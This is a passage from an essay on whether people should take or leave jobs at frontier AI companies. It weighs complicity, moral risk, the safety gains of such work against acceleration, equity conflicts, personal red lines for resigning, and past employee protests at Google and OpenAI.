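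A clerk who spent that night asleep in Lincoln made no less difference to what happened to Dresden than the navigator did, since neither changed it. But a survivor who met both men after the war could reasonably ask the navigator to explain himself, and the navigator would probably feel that he owed an explanation. Kutz seems right about this. It's less clear how strong a reason the navigator had to stay at home, since his absence would have saved nobody. If he would have been shot for refusing to fly, few people would say that he had to die rather than join a raid that would go ahead identically without him. If his death would have saved the city, many would at least hesitate to say that he could fly. So participation seems to give a person a reason to refuse, but that reason is weaker than the reason not to cause the same harm.

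### Four employees

*On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin, gives a more detailed account that distinguishes complicity from participation. People who carry out a wrong together are co-principals, meaning that each is a main wrongdoer. A complicit person only contributes to somebody else's wrong, and does so knowingly but needn't want it to succeed.

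They think four things determine how much blame a complicit person deserves:

- how bad the main wrong is;
- how responsible the person is for contributing, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily and what they knew;
- how much they contributed;
- how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose.

According to Lepora and Goodin's 2017 précis of their book, a contribution to a wrong must be causal, or at least potentially causal. The word "potentially" matters for employees whom a company could easily replace. Lepora and Goodin define a contribution's centrality as the proportion of the possible ways the wrong could come about, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is necessary. A back-up assassin has some centrality even if the first assassin kills the target, because the first might have missed. Similarly, an easily replaced engineer usually has low centrality, but not zero.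 The size of a contribution also depends on how close it is to the harm, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the person helped to make the plan or only followed it.

An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula as

$$\text{blame} = (R \times B \times C) + (R \times P)$$

where $R$ is responsibility, $B$ the badness of the main wrong, $C$ the contribution and $P$ the shared purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an $R$ of zero, and so deserves no blame. Someone with a $P$ of zero can still deserve plenty. The formula is only a rough guide, and one feature of it is odd. Because $P$ isn't multiplied by $B$, sharing a shoplifter's purpose seems to count for as much as sharing a murderer's.

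Let the main wrong be that a company exposes everyone to a chance of catastrophe in order to build superintelligence first. Its badness is the same for everyone who works there, but the other factors vary a great deal:

| Employee | Contribution | Knowledge of the danger | Shares the aim of building it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | Large and hard to reverse | High | Usually |
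| Alignment researcher | Partly helps the company, partly reduces the danger | Very high | Sometimes |
| Salesperson | Indirect, through revenue | Moderate | Partly |
| Cook | Tiny | Whatever is in the news | No |

The pretraining researcher may be more than complicit. Lepora and Goodin consider the idea that the actions of bomber pilots together constitute the bombing. If training a model is what creates the danger, the people who train it are carrying out the wrong, even though somebody else gave the order. The summary similarly distinguishes a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm, which contributes to any abuses that follow, from consultants who install a system so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people, and it counts the consultants as co-principals. A pretraining researcher at a frontier company is more like the consultants than the facial recognition researcher,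 because the work goes into a particular model for a known purpose.

The alignment researcher probably understands the danger best, so can't claim ignorance. A safer model is also easier to sell, and its safety may reassure people who would otherwise want the company to stop. Alignment researchers also differ in their aims. One may want the company to win, while another would be delighted if a law closed the company and is trying to limit the damage until then.

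Aid workers sometimes face a similar problem when they can reach starving people only by supplying a warlord. Lepora and Goodin think a person may contribute to a wrong as the lesser evil, but should still recognise it as an evil (see the summary). Gregory Mellema holds in *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (2016) that an accomplice's contribution is always blameworthy, so on his view an alignment researcher who was right to take the job couldn't be an accomplice. Lepora and Goodin's view seems better, because it lets the researcher regret having helped the company without concluding that they should have turned down the job.

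The salesperson's contracts help to pay for the next training run. Many salespeople think more about this quarter's targets than about superintelligence, which is a weak excuse. Lepora and Goodin require only that a person should have known what they were contributing to, and the companies' own chief executives have publicly acknowledged the danger of extinction. A salesperson whose customers are hospitals can fairly cite the benefit to patients as a reason in favour of the job, but that benefit doesn't show that the revenue contributes nothing to the danger.

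Even an AI company's cook may contribute slightly to its research, because good free lunches can keep researchers at their desks. But the cook would do the same work for a law firm and doesn't share the company's aims, so complicity gives the cook hardly any reason to refuse the job. If it gave the cook a strong reason, the people who supply the company's electricity or clean its windows would have one too.

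### A risk that may never come about

The catastrophe may never happen, and then none of these people would be complicit in one. Suppose a man hands his car keys to a drunk friend, who drives home safely. The man is complicit in drunk driving, but not in a death, because nobody died. If imposing a risk is itself wrong, the company does wrong as soon as it creates the danger, and its employees can be complicit before any catastrophe happens.

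Somebody who thinks that only the harm itself wrongs people can't know whether an act has wronged anyone until they know whether it caused harm. Parfit thinks that what someone deserves can't depend on luck. He describes remembering that he has left the baby in the bath. As he runs upstairs, it is natural to think that how badly he has acted depends on whether the baby has drowned, but he thinks people should resist this thought. On the opposite view, strangely, a company's staff who risk causing extinction have done something terrible only if it happens, when nobody will be left to blame them.

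Most people at a company like Anthropic also sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe. This matters morally, because a company that ran the same risk out of indifference would be worse. But people can do wrong with the best intentions. Imagine a charity that expects an epidemic and puts an untested vaccine into a village's water supply without asking anyone, because it thinks a rival's vaccine is more dangerous. A nurse who helps is trying to save lives, but that doesn't answer the villagers' objection that nobody asked them.

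An employee may know about the danger and honestly believe that the company is right to accept it. According to the summary, people who don't know they are contributing to a wrong aren't complicit, which would clear this employee completely. That is too generous unless the belief is also reasonable. Pay, friendships and years of effort make it easier to believe that one's employer is right. But if the careful-leader argument is correct and strong enough to override people's claims against being put in danger, the company may be doing nothing wrong overall. An applicant usually can't be sure whether the company is doing wrong.

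### A serious chance of doing wrong

Suppose that, after considering all of this, an applicant thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that taking the job is permissible and a 30 per cent chance that it is seriously wrong. Alexander Guerrero and Dan Moller have both argued that it can be a mistake to accept just because accepting is probably permissible.

In *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007), Guerrero argues that if someone knows that they don't know whether a living thing has significant moral status, they are blameworthy for killing it unless they believe that something of substantial moral importance compels them to. The principle resembles the rule that a hunter shouldn't fire into a bush when there might be a child behind it. Unlike the hunter, though, the person Guerrero describes may know exactly what is there and be unsure how much it matters.

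Moller, in *Abortion and Moral Risk* (2011), imagines a medical school dean choosing between two research plans. Plan A involves slightly less paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee think Plan B is permissible, but four of them think Plan A would be a moral catastrophe. The dean chooses Plan A to save paperwork. Even if the other six are right about Plan A, he seems to have acted badly. Moller concludes that the risk of doing wrong is itself a reason against an act, although other reasons can outweigh it. The strength of this reason depends on how likely the act is to be wrong, how wrong it would be, and how much the person would have to give up to avoid it.

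Brian Weatherson objects in *Running Risks Morally* (2014). He agrees that the hunter should hold fire, because a child might be there and a good person cares about children. But he thinks good people care about things like other people's welfare, honesty and their friends, rather than about avoiding wrongdoing as such. Following the philosopher Michael Smith, he regards a basic concern with doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be, as a kind of fetish. This is close to Williams's complaint about self-indulgence, since someone who hedges against being a wrongdoer may be thinking mainly about their own record.

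Weatherson's objection works against an applicant who only wants a clean record, but most of an applicant's uncertainty is at least partly about facts. They may not know whether the job would raise the chance of catastrophe, whether the company is more careful than its rivals, or who would do the work instead, and Weatherson accepts that people should be cautious when they are unsure of facts like these. Even moral doubts are usually about other people. An applicant who isn't sure whether a farmer in Malawi has a right not to be endangered can worry, out of concern for the farmer, that they are overlooking something they owe him.

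Moral caution has two other problems. It can demand a great deal, because there is a serious chance that many ordinary habits are wrong. Someone who refuses an AI job on these grounds but eats chicken every day would need to explain why, since chicken is easier to give up than a career. Caution can also favor either choice. Declining is safe for most people, but someone with a rare ability to make AI safer might do something seriously wrong by declining, so caution doesn't settle what that person should do.

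### What refusing costs

The dean's choice looks so bad because he could have avoided the risk by doing a little paperwork. How much someone would give up by refusing a job affects whether the reason to decline is decisive, though not whether the company wrongs anyone. If someone is offered two jobs they would enjoy equally, and only one is at a company that may be endangering everyone, even a weak reason to decline that job should be enough. Many people who get offers from frontier AI companies are in roughly this position, because their skills are valuable elsewhere.

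They may still give up a lot of money. Suppose the AI company offers \$500,000 a year and a medical software firm offers \$250,000. Either salary would make them rich by most people's standards, so taking the lower one probably wouldn't make their life much worse, and that is what matters morally. It would be different if they really intended to give the extra \$250,000 away, like MacAskill's Sophie, because the loss would then fall on other people.

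Refusing a job would be a serious hardship for some people. George had small children, poor health and no other offer. A foreign worker may lose the right to stay in the country without the job, and a new graduate may have debts, or parents who depend on the salary. Lepora and Goodin's framework allows for this, because people under pressure act less voluntarily. In the summary's example, an employer threatens to dismiss an engineer unless she helps to build an oppressive system. According to the summary, she is still complicit, but such a threat can reduce her blame. Needing to pay the rent excuses a person less than a death threat would, but more than wanting a second house would.

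Refusing can also mean giving up a vocation. Williams says that a person can be committed to a career, or even to their own genius. A scientist who has spent ten years learning to train very large models may find that only a few companies own enough computers for the work. A salary elsewhere would not replace that work, so integrity can count in favour of accepting the job as well as against it. Joseph Rotblat joined the bomb project for a reason he took seriously, and gave up this kind of work when the reason no longer applied.

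The people with the strongest reasons to refuse are often those who could most easily turn the job down. The pretraining researcher contributes a great deal, knows about the danger and could find another good job, though perhaps not their first choice. The cook contributes almost nothing and may need the wages for rent. The salesperson is somewhere in between. "People need their jobs" is therefore a good defence of the cook but usually a poor one of the pretraining researcher. The alignment researcher is an exception, because the strength of their reason to refuse depends mainly on how much their work would reduce the danger.

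## Taking the job in order to reduce the risk

A person can accept most of the argument for declining and still take the job. An alignment researcher may agree that the danger is real, that no company has a right to impose it and that racing makes it worse, but expect to reduce the danger by more than they add to it. Coxon's colleagues gave him a similar answer, that they would make their own work as safe as possible.

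### What someone inside can do

80,000 Hours lists four kinds of work at frontier AI companies that aim directly at reducing the risk: technical safety research, some governance research and advocacy, writing the rules a company follows before it releases a model, and information security. Security work includes preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy. The charity thinks people in these jobs can lower the risk even if their employer raises it overall. It guesses that protecting a powerful model from theft is useful no matter how irresponsible the company is, but that working in the same company's communications department isn't.

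Insiders can study models the company hasn't released, with far more computing power than a university could offer. They are also better placed to get safety methods used. A safety method protects nobody until someone builds it into a model, and an outsider who publishes one depends on an engineer at the company to read the paper, believe it and persuade a manager. Critics reply that a company's ordinary engineers could implement an outsider's method if it clearly worked. That may be true of finished methods, but most are unfinished, and somebody has to adapt them to each new model.

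Jobs aimed at reducing the risk are hard to fill, because they require technical skill, a good understanding of the danger and often years of experience. A good security engineer's contribution is more valuable when candidates are scarce, though scarcity also makes a capabilities researcher's contribution more worrying.

In a video interview released by the non-profit Palisade Research in September 2026, Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high". He said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk, according to Smartmania's Czech news report on the interviews, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety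 risk*, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, describes the companies as racing each other "kind of blindfolded" and says it's anybody's guess whether they will cure cancer or leave everyone dead. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that too many of them come from safety teams.

Influence over the company is a weaker reason to join. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Palisade that it was getting harder to shape the technology's direction before she left in 2024. Sam Altman told employees who objected to OpenAI's work for the Pentagon, "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Anthropic has a better reputation, but Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research there until February 2026, wrote in his resignation letter that he had repeatedly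 seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

Employees have more power together. OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated as chief executive in 2023 by threatening to leave, though this overruled a board that had dismissed him for alleged dishonesty. Individuals sometimes gain influence by luck. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he joined DeepMind expecting to do his own research and ended up running the team because its leader stepped down a few months later.

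*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) considers what a few worried employees could do at a company that mostly ignores them. They could gather evidence of danger, implement some safety measures and do alignment research. But anything they did would have to be cheap, use little computing power and cause their colleagues hardly any trouble, or the company would undo it. An applicant who takes the job but wouldn't accept those limits is relying on the company to allow more.

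Policy staff at an AI company can influence more than one company, but they have a conflict of interest because they help write rules for their own employer. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and was quietly circulating. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only by proving to a single federal court that it posed an imminent risk, and the order would expire after 45 days. States would lose the power to require safety plans or independent tests. Someone who joined Anthropic's policy team might get the 45-day limit extended to a year, but they might instead spend their time defending it.

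### 80,000 Hours' advice and what has changed

80,000 Hours sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". Its rule of thumb is to avoid work when a main effect would be to speed up progress towards AI that would transform society, at least until somebody knows how to build such AI safely. It allows exceptions because the same work may reduce the risk by more than the faster progress increases it. For most other jobs, including sales, marketing, recruitment and operations, it recommends against applying unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping them succeed.

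The charity based this advice partly on three surveys of people it regards as experts. The first was about whether someone worried about AI should be open to capabilities work. One respondent was the adviser who thought one more author at a large conference would hardly matter. The charity chose the experts itself and says many of the questions remain highly debated, so the surveys are better evidence of what informed people in its circle think than of who is right.

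Most of the text dates from August 2024, when 80,000 Hours revised it because events over the previous year had made it more concerned about these companies. For example, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team left and the company dissolved the team, which had reportedly not received the 20 per cent of computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised it. A researcher who joins a safety team for the computing power should probably ask how much of it the team received last month.

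Some of the review's advice is out of date. It praised Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example to other companies, but the company has since dropped its pledge to pause. The review also recommended these jobs to people early in their careers, because the skills, contacts and credentials would help them do more good later. It made that case when the companies seemed likely to reach their goal "potentially in the next few decades". If Coxon's former colleagues are right that everything could be decided by the end of this decade, a junior employee may not have time to use what they learn. On the other hand, the review came too early to credit Anthropic for letting METR's evaluators in and delaying a model.

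The charity's tone has changed as well. In 2024 it advised employees to be selective about which objections they raised and to spend nearly all their time doing their jobs well, since criticism carries more weight from a high performer. Wiblin, who hosts its podcast, now wants staff to object "loudly and clearly", and sometimes to resign in public.

### Carlsmith's decision

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, to Anthropic, to help write Claude's constitution. One reader commented that his essay about the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, reads as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". In it, Carlsmith puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing that or playing an important part in it, and that no private company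 should be able to impose such a risk on everybody. He denies that cures for diseases and economic growth justify building superintelligence with today's knowledge, and says the only viable justification is that somebody else may build it anyway.

Carlsmith's main reply is that a good job can exist inside a harmful institution. Joining a harmful institution usually strengthens whatever it is already doing, but a particular person's work can counteract this, and he thinks some safety researchers at companies worse than Anthropic are right to be there. He also believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, although he is less sure of this than he would like. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he adds that this is hard to imagine properly because Anthropic's present staff would all be doing something else.

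The reply is sound, but how far it applies depends on the job. Carlsmith raises an objection to his own job: most of the danger may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, and a better constitution won't help with those. He gives this some weight, but answers that an AI could also do terrible damage by following badly written instructions, as in the story of King Midas, and that the instructions may affect whether people can use an AI to seize power. These are good reasons for somebody to do the work, but they don't show that it reduces the risk by much, and he doesn't claim to know that it does.

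Carlsmith rejects the idea that everyone worried about AI should campaign for a halt instead. A halt would give people time, but somebody would still have to use it to learn how to make AI safe. That work doesn't have to happen inside a company, though, and Carlsmith admits that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who care about safety. If they all work in one place, they may come to think alike and become reluctant to criticise their employer, and a mistake there will affect most of them at once. He decided to join anyway, adding to this concentration, because this particular job suited him.

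### Why some people say never

Other people advise all engineers to refuse these jobs, including those who want to do safety research. They think no company is on course to control superintelligence, so safety work there mostly makes it easier to keep building. An employee who plans to raise the alarm may not be senior enough to see the alarming evidence, and will probably get only one chance to speak up before the company moves them away from sensitive work. There may also never be a clear moment to do it, because if a company trains ten models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, the tenth may not shock an outsider any more than the ninth did.

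Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, goes further in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025). She argues that one worried person can't influence a company of a thousand people with investors to satisfy, and that the influence "goes entirely the other way". She thought joining the companies was reasonable when they were small. She now thinks the worst effect is on what people say in public, because employees keep quiet under confidentiality agreements, their friends keep quiet out of loyalty, and others keep quiet in case they want to apply for a job.

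Elmore said that if the safety-minded staff all left, almost nothing would change at the companies, but the movement outside would become clearer and more effective. If she is right, those staff aren't doing much direct harm, and the main downside of their jobs is the loss of what they would have said and done elsewhere. That loss is small for a shy engineer who would never have spoken in public, but large for someone who could persuade a senator.

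Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Elmore, said the idea that corruption is inevitable didn't match his impression of the people he knew. He also thought that working at a frontier company could give someone a better platform, because they would know more and the public could see that. Coxon's resignation supports him on that point. Few newspapers would have quoted a 27-year-old mathematician who had turned down both companies. But someone who joins to gain a platform later has to help the company in the meantime, and may no longer want to use the platform when the time comes.

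### When safety work speeds up AI

The standard example of safety research with a mixed effect is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two answers from a model. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This made language models much better at doing what people asked, which also made them much easier to sell. 80,000 Hours counts the technique as alignment research and accepts that it arguably sped up the whole field. The organization still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces the risk on balance, but notes that people disagree strongly about which research does.

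Let $g$ be the number of percentage points of risk that a researcher removes, $d$ the number of days by which their work brings superintelligence forward, and $v$ the number of points of risk that an extra year of safety work would remove. Taking the job lowers the risk if

$$g > v \times \frac{d}{365}$$

In an online debate about these jobs, one side supposed that frontier companies have a 20 per cent chance of building superintelligence safely. A single researcher who raised this to 20.01 per cent, they argued, would have done something incredible, since a hundredth of a percentage point amounts to 800,000 expected lives. The other side replied that researchers at non-profits might have an 80 per cent chance of solving the problem if they had enough time, and that working for a company reduces that time.

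Whether the researcher does net harm depends partly on how long "enough time" is. If it means ten more years, and the chance of success rises evenly from 20 to 80 per cent, each year is worth six points. Speeding up superintelligence by about 15 hours would then cancel the researcher's contribution:

| Value of an extra year of safety work | Acceleration that cancels a gain of 0.01 points |
|---|---|
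| 1 point | 3.7 days |
| 6 points | 15 hours |
| 20 points | 4.4 hours |

Fifteen hours is a lot for one person to bring superintelligence forward. If Anthropic's 5,300 employees together brought it forward by a year, the average employee would account for about an hour and 40 minutes. A safety researcher who sped it up by that much would remove nearly nine times as much risk as they added. But a researcher whose discovery brought it forward by a month, as something like reinforcement learning from human feedback might, would add about half a point of risk, or 50 times what they were assumed to remove.

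So for people who do useful safety research, the answer depends mostly on $d$. It could be close to zero for a security engineer and several weeks for someone who makes models more obedient and so more profitable. An applicant can learn something about $d$ by asking whether the product teams use the safety team's results.

The deeper disagreement is over whether $g$ is zero, in which case none of this matters. The figure of 0.01 isn't absurd, since a hundred such researchers would together remove one point. But it assumes that improving today's training methods can eventually make a superintelligence safe. People who believe this think the best place to work is where the training happens, while those who don't think that even a thousand researchers improving those methods would just make a better product, and that only more time can help.

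The value of a year's delay is the same for every job at the company, so it doesn't help an applicant choose between them, but it does matter when comparing a job there with other work. If a year is worth six points, a campaigner with a one in a thousand chance of winning a two-year delay would remove 0.012 points, slightly more than the researcher's 0.01. Both figures are optimistic for most people doing that work.

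### Money, colleagues and judgement

The people who estimate $g$ and $d$ often want the job themselves, and the pay is one reason to want it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one commenter says that Anthropic offers mid-level engineers and researchers about \$550,000 a year. Much of the pay at AI companies comes as equity, which usually rewards people for staying. 80,000 Hours reports that equity leads some employees to stay longer than they think they should.

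Equity is a particular problem for somebody whose job is to judge whether a model is safe. An evaluator with \$2 million in shares might expect that recommending a long delay would cut the share price by 10 per cent, so an honest recommendation to delay would cost them \$200,000. Another commenter asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking shares. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but said he would accept the equity for now and keep the question open. He wanted the money partly to give away and partly for his own freedom and family. He also pointed out that refusing shares wouldn't remove all the pressure, since an employee with only a salary may still be afraid to annoy their employer.

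Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict either. According to an Anthropic employee in the same discussion, the company matches early staff's equity donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. A person who plans to save thousands of lives with that money has an unselfish reason to want a high share price, and may find that reason easier to give in to than greed.

Another Anthropic employee wrote that the equity hardly affected their decisions, and that they didn't notice its influence when they argued for things that would cost the company money. They thought that their social environment and the wish to keep a secure, high-status job biased them much more. They may be right about that, but not noticing an influence is poor evidence that it is absent. Orlowski and Wateska (1992), in *The Effects of Pharmaceutical Firm Enticements on Physician Prescribing Patterns*, studied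 hospital doctors who went on expenses-paid trips from two drug companies. Most of the doctors had said that the trips wouldn't influence them, but the hospital's use of both drugs more than doubled afterwards. The study was small, and the doctors may have learned something useful on the trips, but the result should make people cautious about claiming that they aren't biased.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same evidence about a road accident and had one argue for the injured motorcyclist and the other for the driver. Before negotiating, each student guessed what a judge would award, and accurate guesses earned a bonus. Those arguing for the motorcyclist guessed higher. In some pairs, the students didn't find out which side they were on until they had read the evidence. Their guesses were closer together,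 and 94 per cent of these pairs settled, compared with 72 per cent of those who had known from the start. Knowing their side seems to have changed how the students read the evidence, even though they had only a small sum at stake and an incentive to guess accurately.

Neither study involved AI researchers, and the interviews with insiders show that a large salary doesn't stop people from believing that AI could kill everyone, since Nanda, Hubinger and Carlsmith all say it could. But that belief doesn't threaten their jobs, which depend instead on the belief that their own work makes things better. All three believe that too. They may well be right, but it is the belief an applicant should be most reluctant to accept from an insider, or to trust in themselves after a year at the company.

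Colleagues make this harder. 80,000 Hours warns that the employees an applicant meets will mostly be honest, but that they work there because they believe in the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, credits Anthropic with working hard on its safety culture, but says that many people there expect to muddle through because they think they are better at running things than their rivals. A newcomer who hears this every day from clever, likeable people will probably come to find it plausible, though it could also be true. Carlsmith refuses to promise that he won't move towards his colleagues' views, and he's right that such a promise would be strange. He was lucky, as he says, to have published his main views on AI before he joined.

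All this supports a weaker claim than Elmore's. Incentives change what people believe, often without their noticing, but some people still leave, as Coxon and Zarkesh did when their colleagues stayed. These departures don't show how many of those who stayed would also have left if the pay had been lower.

### A 25 per cent chance of a horrible mistake

One Anthropic employee who works on capabilities has written that they believe this work reduces existential risk on balance, but that there is about a 25 per cent chance it is a horrible mistake and immensely harmful for the world. They think doing the same work at other AI companies is probably quite bad. This reasoning applies the careful-leader argument to a single career.

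If the work does an amount of good $G$ with a probability of 75 per cent, and an amount of harm $H$ with a probability of 25 per cent, then its expected value is positive only if

$$0.75\,G > 0.25\,H, \quad \text{which means} \quad H < 3G$$

The employee should carry on if the possible good and harm are equally large, but stop if the harm would be more than three times as large as the good, even though they are probably right. The phrase "immensely harmful" doesn't specify how the harm compares with the good. For example, someone who thinks Anthropic could either lower the risk by one point or start an uncontrollable race that raises it by five should not do the work.

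The 25 per cent estimate also came from someone whose career depends on its being low. If $H$ and $G$ are equal, the work does more harm than good in expectation only if the true probability is above 50 per cent, so the person's bias would have to be large to change the verdict. If $H$ is two and a half times $G$, the threshold falls to about 29 per cent, and a very small bias would be enough.

It would be unfair to treat the employee as more reckless than colleagues who have never given a number. Most people who do capabilities work at a frontier company should probably put the chance at 25 per cent or higher, given how little anybody knows about the effects. The employee should then ask what they would expect to see if they were in the bad 25 per cent of cases. If they would see nothing until it was too late, their estimate will stay at 25 per cent, and they will be taking the same risk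 again each year.

### Deciding in advance when to leave

The students who read the evidence before they knew their side judged it more fairly. An applicant is in a similar position until they sign, which makes that the best time to decide what would make them leave. A commenter on Elmore's post suggests announcing two kinds of line in public: yellow lines, at which the person would seriously consider leaving, and red lines, at which they commit to doing so. For a safety researcher, they might look like this:

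| | Yellow line | Red line |
|---|---|---|
| The work | A manager moves a fifth of my time to product work | Most of my work has gone into capabilities for six months |
| The company | It ignores a serious warning from my team | It releases a model that my team has said in writing is too dangerous |
| Speaking | I start avoiding the subject in public | It forbids me to give my own estimate of the risk |
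| The reason I joined | The rival I feared becomes about as careful | The company opposes a binding limit that would cover its rivals too |

Carlsmith settled the point in the third row before he started. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else as long as he speaks only for himself. If he could no longer do roughly as much public writing as he wants, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. The first row matters because jobs change. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try for different ones during the application process.

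A red line has to be something the employee could recognise when it is crossed. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has described when he would stop if he ran an AI company, speaking only for himself. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would have nothing more to do with it. If it might be able to take over and might want to, but nobody could be sure, he would ask what a pause would achieve politically. That approach is sensible for a chief executive but makes a poor red line for an employee, because the uncertain case is the likely one and someone can always argue that a pause would achieve nothing.

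People can also rewrite their red lines, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. This is harder to do quietly if a friend who doesn't work in AI has a copy and asks every six months whether any line has been crossed or changed, and why it was changed. Living on much less than the salary also helps, because someone who needs \$550,000 a year can't easily quit when a line is crossed. It also helps to keep friends whose income doesn't depend on the company.

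Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left Google DeepMind, chose a simpler condition, a time limit. He wrote in *Career update* that he would join Anthropic for a year to work on safety and security, and that he didn't know whether he would then stay or go into academia or independent research. Unlike most employees, someone who has joined for a year needs a reason to stay.

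## What refusing or resigning achieves

Most people who quit over a red line, and many who turn down an offer, hope to change something. A refusal can deprive a company of labour, and if enough people refuse, the company may have to pay more for the work. It can also inform the public, put pressure on managers, or set an example for others. Ignoring a recruiter's email may slightly affect labour and pay, but it doesn't inform the public. Coxon deprived Anthropic of only one researcher, but he reached millions of people.

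The usual terms for leaving an organisation and for complaining to change it are "exit" and "voice", from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Managers can see people leave without learning why. Voice explains the problem but needs somebody to listen, and it often works better when the speaker might leave. But exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most tend to leave first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad partly because the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries.

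Turning down an offer is a mild kind of exit, and it involves no voice unless the applicant gives a reason. Its effect on labour depends on who takes the job instead.

### Who takes the disputed work

Employers should have to pay more for work that people dislike. Adam Smith thought opera singers earned so much partly because the public looked down on them. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested the idea with Swiss wages from 2010 to 2016. They asked students, and later a broader sample of the Swiss public, how immoral they considered various industries, such as arms manufacture, tobacco wholesaling and lending. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7 to 15 per cent more, after allowing for differences such as workers' age and experience. The industries may differ in ways that the data don't capture, so the economists also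 ran two laboratory experiments.

The first experiment had 240 participants. They began by playing a game in which they could earn money by lying about a die roll, at the expense of another player and a donation to UNICEF. About a quarter lied for gain. They then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for work advising a client. In some groups the job was to give honest advice, and almost everyone wanted the work. In others the job was to recommend the only one of ten options that would earn the client nothing and cost UNICEF the price of one child's malaria treatment. The honest job paid about 3 Swiss francs a round. Pay for the dishonest job stayed 1.5 to 3 francs above that, and employers filled fewer of the dishonest posts.

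People who refused could therefore prevent some harm. In the second experiment, with 354 participants, they couldn't, because a computer took any job that people left. The harmful job involved passing on a false claim about gun deaths and moving money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. A worker could give up 0.2 francs to move only 0.4 francs instead of 0.6. Someone who cared only about results should have wanted this job as much as a matching one that moved money the other way. The people who hadn't lied in the opening game didn't behave like that:

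| Job | Could a refusal leave it undone? | Sought by those who hadn't lied | Sought by those who had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, first experiment | Yes | 62% | 91% |
| Harmful, second experiment | No | 79% | 97% |
| Beneficial, second experiment | No | 96% | 98% |

The choice in the second experiment resembles the one faced by George, the chemist in Williams's story. Some scrupulous people evidently refuse such work even when refusing does no good, and Schneider and colleagues conclude that these people mainly don't want to be involved.

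The older chemist's warning about a keener rival also has some support. Across the harmful and beneficial jobs, the honest group paid for the better outcome 40 per cent of the time and the liars 16 per cent. If the same rates hold for the harmful job alone, replacing an honest worker with a liar increases the harm by about 9 per cent. But people in the harmful job chose the better outcome about twice as often as people in the beneficial one, so someone who accepts disputed work isn't necessarily indifferent to the harm. Higher pay may have made generosity easier for those in the harmful job, or they may have wanted to make up for taking it.

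A good reputation lowers the pay workers ask for. For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Burbano recruited people for short jobs on two online marketplaces and told some of them about the employer's social responsibility. In one experiment, those people asked for 44 per cent less than the others. In the other, Burbano found only a marginal effect on average, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded. Conscience may not explain all of this. Burbano told Columbia Business School that purely self-interested workers also prefer responsible employers, because a company that treats the community well seems more likely to treat its staff well.

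Nobody in these experiments was choosing a career, but if the results carry over to AI, Anthropic's reputation for safety probably helps it recruit some people. Publicly refusing to work there for ethical reasons could then hurt it more than it would hurt a company without that reputation. That gives critics some leverage over Anthropic, but critics who think the other companies are worse could end up doing more harm to the company they think is better.

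Having to raise pay is unlikely to slow a rich company much. If each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees earned \$550,000 a year, a 10 per cent rise would cost about \$290 million. In September, Nolan reported that the company might list its shares at a valuation approaching \$2 trillion, nearly 7,000 times that amount. The extra money would also go to people still willing to do the work. Managers would probably worry more about a shortage of good candidates than about the wage bill. Schneider and colleagues note that British American Tobacco and Philip Morris have told shareholders that their image makes recruitment difficult. Enough private refusals can therefore eventually come to the attention of a company's owners.

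### What staff won at Google and OpenAI

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would let the contract lapse in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The employees' protest was probably the main cause, since the Pentagon still wanted the work and Google had no other obvious reason to drop it. A dozen resignations alone would hardly have mattered to a company of Google's size, but they showed that some of the signatories were serious.

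The Pentagon continued its drone work with other contractors, so the employees changed Google's actions far more than the Pentagon's. In 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

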